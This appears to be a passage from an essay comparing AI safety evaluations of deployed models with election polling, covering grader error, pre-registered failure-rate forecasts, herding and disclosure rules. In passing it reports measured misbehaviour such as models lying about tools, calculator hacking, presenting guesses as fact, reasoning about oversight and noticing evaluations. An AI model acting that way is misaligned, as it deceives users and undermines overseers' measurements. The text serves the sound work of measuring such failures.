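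Checking the flagged replies works much better. Suppose people review 300 of the 1,090 at random and confirm 25 as failures. The corrected count is

1,090 × 25 / 300 ≈ 91 failures

or 0.009%, with a margin of about ±0.003 percentage points. Reviewing all 1,090 would remove that sampling error.

The grader still missed ten failures. People could read 3,000 unflagged replies and would almost certainly find none of these failures. By the rule of three, that would rule out only failure rates above 0.1% among the unflagged replies. The evaluator can instead give the grader 200 replies that people have already confirmed as failures. If it catches 180, its detection rate is 90%, and 91 / 0.9 gives an estimate of about 101 failures in the million, close to the true 100. If the known failures are more obvious than those in real use, the grader will miss more than the evaluator thinks. The human reviewers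 also need clear instructions and should check some of each other's labels.

In its study of reasoning about oversight, OpenAI reported only cases that staff had confirmed. These made up about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. The 0.12% for GPT-5.2 in the table above comes from a monitoring model without human review. False flags from the monitor might explain part of the gap, but the figures may also cover different models.

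Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that their rates describe what the graders flagged. For violent wrongdoing, the graders flagged 15.9 replies per 100,000. That figure includes any false flags, so these can't have exceeded 0.016% of replies, but they could still account for a large part of the 15.9.

### A different grader or less information

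Evaluators can also test how much a result depends on the grader by repeating the evaluation with another one. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on WildChat conversations. They worried that their OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models, so they repeated the ranking with o3 as the grader. Only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, and the average model moved by about half a place.

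This shows that the ranking did not depend on one grader. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share the same preference. Two graders can also agree on the order while one flags twice as many replies as the other. In OpenAI's own measurements, the monitor in the awareness study found mentions of an evaluation in 18 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.2 conversations, while the grader in the forecasting study found them in about 10. Different samples or instructions may explain some of that gap.

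In their other check, Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' reasoning from the grader, since outside evaluators usually can't see it. Across the categories of misaligned behaviour, the typical error in the WildChat estimates rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as fact. That makes sense, because without the reasoning, a confident wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

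Reading a model's reasoning helps a grader only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or leave out important steps. The grader could then miss more failures, which would lower the measured failure rate even if the models had not improved.

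## How can evaluators learn from their misses as pollsters do?

An evaluator can't tell in advance how far an old log, an artificial environment or a poor grader will distort a forecast. Pollsters are just as unsure about refusals and turnout, but after every election anyone can compare their polls with the published vote totals and see how far off they were. Gallup gave up quotas after 1948, and state pollsters began weighting by education after 2016, because the vote counts had exposed errors that the margins of error did not cover.

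### Reviews after an election

The first reviews appear within days. Keeter published Pew's initial look at the 2026 polls three days after the vote, and Morris followed a week later with a more detailed one. AAPOR's reviews take longer because they use data that no single pollster has.

AAPOR appointed a task force of 16 people to review the 2024 election polls. They collected 2,631 surveys by 219 organisations, covering 194 contests, and compared those from the final two weeks with the certified results. They also asked 86 of the most active organisations to complete a questionnaire about their methods and to share the individual responses behind at least one poll. Thirty-nine completed the questionnaire and 24 shared data.

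Pooling helps because a pollster can't learn much from one miss. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone often moves the lead by 3 or 4 points. Many misses in the same direction are much harder to blame on chance. Morris reports that Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races in 2026. If each race were a separate coin toss, a split that lopsided would turn up about once in 230 elections.

The reviews have their own nonresponse, since only 28% of the organisations AAPOR approached shared data. Campaigns also keep some polls private and release others because the results make them look good. The choice of dates also matters because, as Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, the usual models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between a poll and the election.

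Reviews also depend on someone archiving old polls. AAPOR describes the loss of the Pollster.com archive after 2016 as a significant setback, and ABC has since closed FiveThirtyEight, which supplied much of the 2024 data.

### Error records for each pollster

Some organisations keep a running score for each pollster. VoteHub's scorecards, which Stevenson used to decide which firms to compare, combine measures including the size of a firm's errors, its habitual lean, and how often its polls were accurate to within their stated margins of error.

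That last measure can be calculated for 2026 from Stevenson, who gives the error and the stated margin for 21 final Senate polls by four firms. The errors are in the lead between candidates, so each margin has to be doubled. After doubling, 17 of the 21 results (81%) fall within the margin, whereas a 95% margin should cover about 20.

A short record is a poor guide to a pollster's quality. VoteHub gave InsiderAdvantage an A and AtlasIntel a B, but in Stevenson's comparison InsiderAdvantage's average error, based on only four races, was twice AtlasIntel's.

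### Herding

A public record also gives pollsters a reason to publish results close to each other's. If a firm's data show an 8-point lead and other polls show 3, it may publish 4, or publish nothing. This practice, called herding, protects the firm from an embarrassing miss but deprives readers of the new information in the poll.

Too little variation between polls is one warning sign. Leads from simple random samples of 1,000 people would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so a much narrower spread looks suspicious, though it isn't proof because weighting by past vote also makes polls agree.

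AAPOR therefore tested for herding using the order in which polls came out. A firm can copy only results that have already been published, so if it herds, its polls should be closer to the average of other firms' polls from the previous seven days than to the average from the next seven. In 2024, only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones, and a test of many firms will sometimes flag one by chance.

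This test would miss some herding, because earlier and later polls would look the same if every firm copied a steady average. The task force's experiment with raw data is stronger evidence. Among polls that recorded past vote, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points before weighting. Giving every poll the same demographic weights reduced it to 5.2, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to about 4.1. The firms' own weights left it at 4.8, so ordinary weighting could produce that much agreement without any copying. However, a firm that herded might have been less willing to share its data.

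Similar polls can still be wrong. Shortly before the 2026 election, the Washington Post found that polls varied less than expected in 13 of 27 races, including the Texas Senate race, according to Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026). The newspaper suggested past-vote weighting as one possible reason. The Texas polls then missed by about 9 points.

A developer could herd toward its previous model's results. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. A team that distrusted such a large increase might have adjusted the simulation until it forecast a smaller one.

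### How wrong the stated margins are

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, when the average error no longer changed much from week to week.

They measured the error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote, which is half the error in the lead. The root-mean-square error across all the polls was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins implied.

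| Office | Typical error from chance alone | Actual typical error | Results inside the 95% margin | Average error shared by a race's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% | 1.2 |

To estimate the shared error in the last column, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues treated each poll as the true result plus two errors, one common to all polls of that race and one specific to the poll. The common error probably arises because pollsters miss the same people and make similar assumptions about turnout. Averaging more polls doesn't reduce it. Common errors for different offices in the same state are also correlated, at 0.39 to 0.50.

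Over the whole period, the errors were centred near zero, so the polls did not consistently favour either party. A pollster could not have fixed them by adding a few points to one side. What the record does support is a wider interval. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend building past errors into the stated margin:

total error = √( sampling error² + other error² )

For Senate polls, the other error is √(3.7² − 2.0²) ≈ 3.1 points. Adding it to the sampling error gives these 95% margins on a candidate's share:

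| Respondents | Stated margin | Stated margin doubled | Margin with past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±13.9 | ±9.2 |
| 800 | ±3.5 | ±6.9 | ±7.0 |
| 3,200 | ±1.7 | ±3.5 | ±6.3 |

Doubling the margin of error works only for polls of about average size, although many people remember the study as a rule to double it. In *Survey Statistics* (2026), a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the paper, agreed that doubling is not a general rule.

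### An interval for a model's failure rate

The same approach works for the GPT-5.4 forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In 19 of the 20 categories, the real rate was between two-thirds and about 3.5 times the forecast. In the other category, calculator hacking, it was 21 times the forecast.

Suppose the next simulation uses 200,000 conversations and forecasts 10 failures per 100,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 6 to 14. Past errors suggest a range of about 7 to 35, and even a range that wide would not have included the actual rate of calculator hacking. A developer that will accept no more than 20 failures per 100,000 might release the model given the first range but hesitate given the second.

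The range extends so much further upward because the nine largest errors were all underestimates. The categories shared a log, an environment and a grader, so they could easily err in the same direction, as polls do. For the same reason, a developer learns less from 20 categories in one release than from 20 separate releases, just as a pollster learns less from 20 states in one election year than from 20 elections. OpenAI has also changed its simulation since then, so the next errors may be smaller or tend toward overestimates. Multiplying every new forecast by a fixed amount would be premature.

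### Writing the forecast down first

A developer can build such a record only if it fixes the forecast and the scoring method before it knows the outcome. In Williams and colleagues' procedure, the team finalizes its list of failure types, freezes the grader's instructions and records the forecast rates. After release, it applies the same instructions to real conversations. It then checks whether the list missed an important type of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were to the observed rates.

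The forecast can be compared with the real results only if the grader's instructions stay the same. If a new grader flagged twice as many replies, a perfect forecast would look half as large as it should be. Keeping the same grader also preserves its mistakes, so the developer should save the simulated replies. If it later has a better grader, it can regrade both the simulated and real replies.

Williams and colleagues registered their research plan on a public website. They predicted that the simulation would beat both a forecast of no change and estimates based on Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a set rate. They filed this version on March 6, 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release.

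On April 20, they filed new forecasts from an improved simulation, keeping the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the measured outcomes until the next day, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for weeks, so the team may have learned something about its behaviour in other ways.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found the two mistakes in its comparison figures and corrected them. The paper reports the results at all three stages, where p is the probability of doing at least this well by chance:

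| Version | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The first hypothesis failed at every stage. The second looked well supported in April but less so after the corrections, and the team says the final result should not count as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones the team completed before release, did not clearly beat either alternative. The third hypothesis held up, since an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. That result depends on how well the audit can detect new kinds.

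Without the registration, the team could have published only the final p of 0.047, and readers could not have known how much it had changed.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

An election takes place whatever the polls predict, but a developer may respond to an unfavorable forecast by withholding or retraining the model, which leaves no outcome to check the forecast against.

Scoring forecasts only for released models can distort the record even if the forecasts are sound. Suppose every new model would fail 20 times per 100,000 in real use, and the simulation forecasts 15 half the time and 25 the other half. If a developer releases only models with a forecast below 20, it will score only the forecasts of 15, and the record will consist entirely of underestimates even though the simulation is right on average. Developers should publish their forecasts for withheld models too, so that readers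 can see how many are missing from the score. If employees use a withheld model, the developer can at least measure its failures in that use.

Severe failures cause a different problem because they may be too rare to score. If one forecast is 1 failure per 10 million replies and another is 10 per 10 million, they predict 0.07 and 0.7 failures in a sample of 700,000 replies. The chance of finding none in that sample is 93% under the first forecast and 50% under the second. A developer who found none would learn very little about which forecast was better, although the second implies ten times as much harm.

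### What outsiders could check

The largest difference from polling is that only the developer sees the traffic. The developer also draws the sample, runs the grader and decides whether to publish the error, whereas a pollster does not control the vote count.

Developers have begun to publish some of this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports how closely a simulation of GPT-5.5 matched that model's real failure rates. This comparison tests the environment rather than a forecast made before release. Williams and colleagues propose that system cards include the forecasts and their later scores.

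Outsiders could already verify parts of such a record. A public registry shows when the developer filed a forecast, and anyone with the published counts can recalculate the scores. But checking the counts requires access to the developer's systems.

Sheahan and Carroll used public chats to estimate failure rates without private prompts, but they could check the estimates only because OpenAI had the real rates. They suggest that other companies test public datasets against their own private traffic. Outside researchers would then know how large an error to expect for each company's models, though they would still have to trust the company's measurements.

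In AAPOR's reviews, competing polling firms gave individual survey responses to a committee, which kept them confidential and published only combined results. AI companies could also give a similar committee graded results with the text of the conversations removed. To check the grading, committee members would still have to read some conversations inside each company, which would require stronger privacy protection than a poll does.

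### What an evaluation should disclose

Polls are easier to review when pollsters explain their methods. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) lists 12 items that researchers must disclose as soon as they release results, and others that they must supply within 30 days of a request. AAPOR members also expect each other to share datasets that don't identify respondents, although a researcher may withhold these for up to a year.

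The rules require pollsters to state whether the sample is a probability sample and to name the weighting variables and the source of each total. Pollsters who use a sample of volunteers may report a margin of error only if they fully explain the model behind it. The June 2026 version adds an item requiring researchers to state what they used AI for and how people checked its work. It also bars them from calling AI-generated answers a poll.

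Firms that join AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative* pledge to disclose their methods routinely. AAPOR does not judge the quality of those methods, so a firm can disclose a bad sample in full and stay a member. Many firms outside the initiative disclose too little. The 2024 task force found that published polls often left out details of weighting, turnout models or the sampling frame.

A similar list for safety evaluations might look like this:

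| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who designed, paid for and ran the evaluation, and what the developer could change or veto |
| Target population | The product, users, languages and period that the result describes |
| Sampling frame | The source of the prompts, every exclusion, and the share of traffic that each exclusion and opting out removed |
| Selection | Whether each prompt had a known chance of selection, whether the unit was a user, conversation or turn, and which prompts a model wrote |
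| Dates | When users wrote the prompts and when the new model answered them |
| Test conditions | The model version, standing instructions, tools, safeguards and known differences from the released product |
| Grading | The grader's exact instructions, its rates of false flags and missed failures, and how people checked them |
| Counts and precision | The numbers of replies and failures, and a margin that allows for clustering and weighting |
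| Weighting | The variables and the source of each total, or a statement that the results are unweighted |
| Forecast record | The date of registration, all later changes, the scoring rule, and the errors of earlier forecasts |
| Limits | Failures too rare for the sample to detect, and whether the test included attackers |

OpenAI's study covers much of this list by reporting its exclusions, dates, sample sizes and corrections. It does not report what share of ChatGPT traffic the exclusions removed, or how often its graders were wrong. A developer could publish both figures without revealing any conversations.
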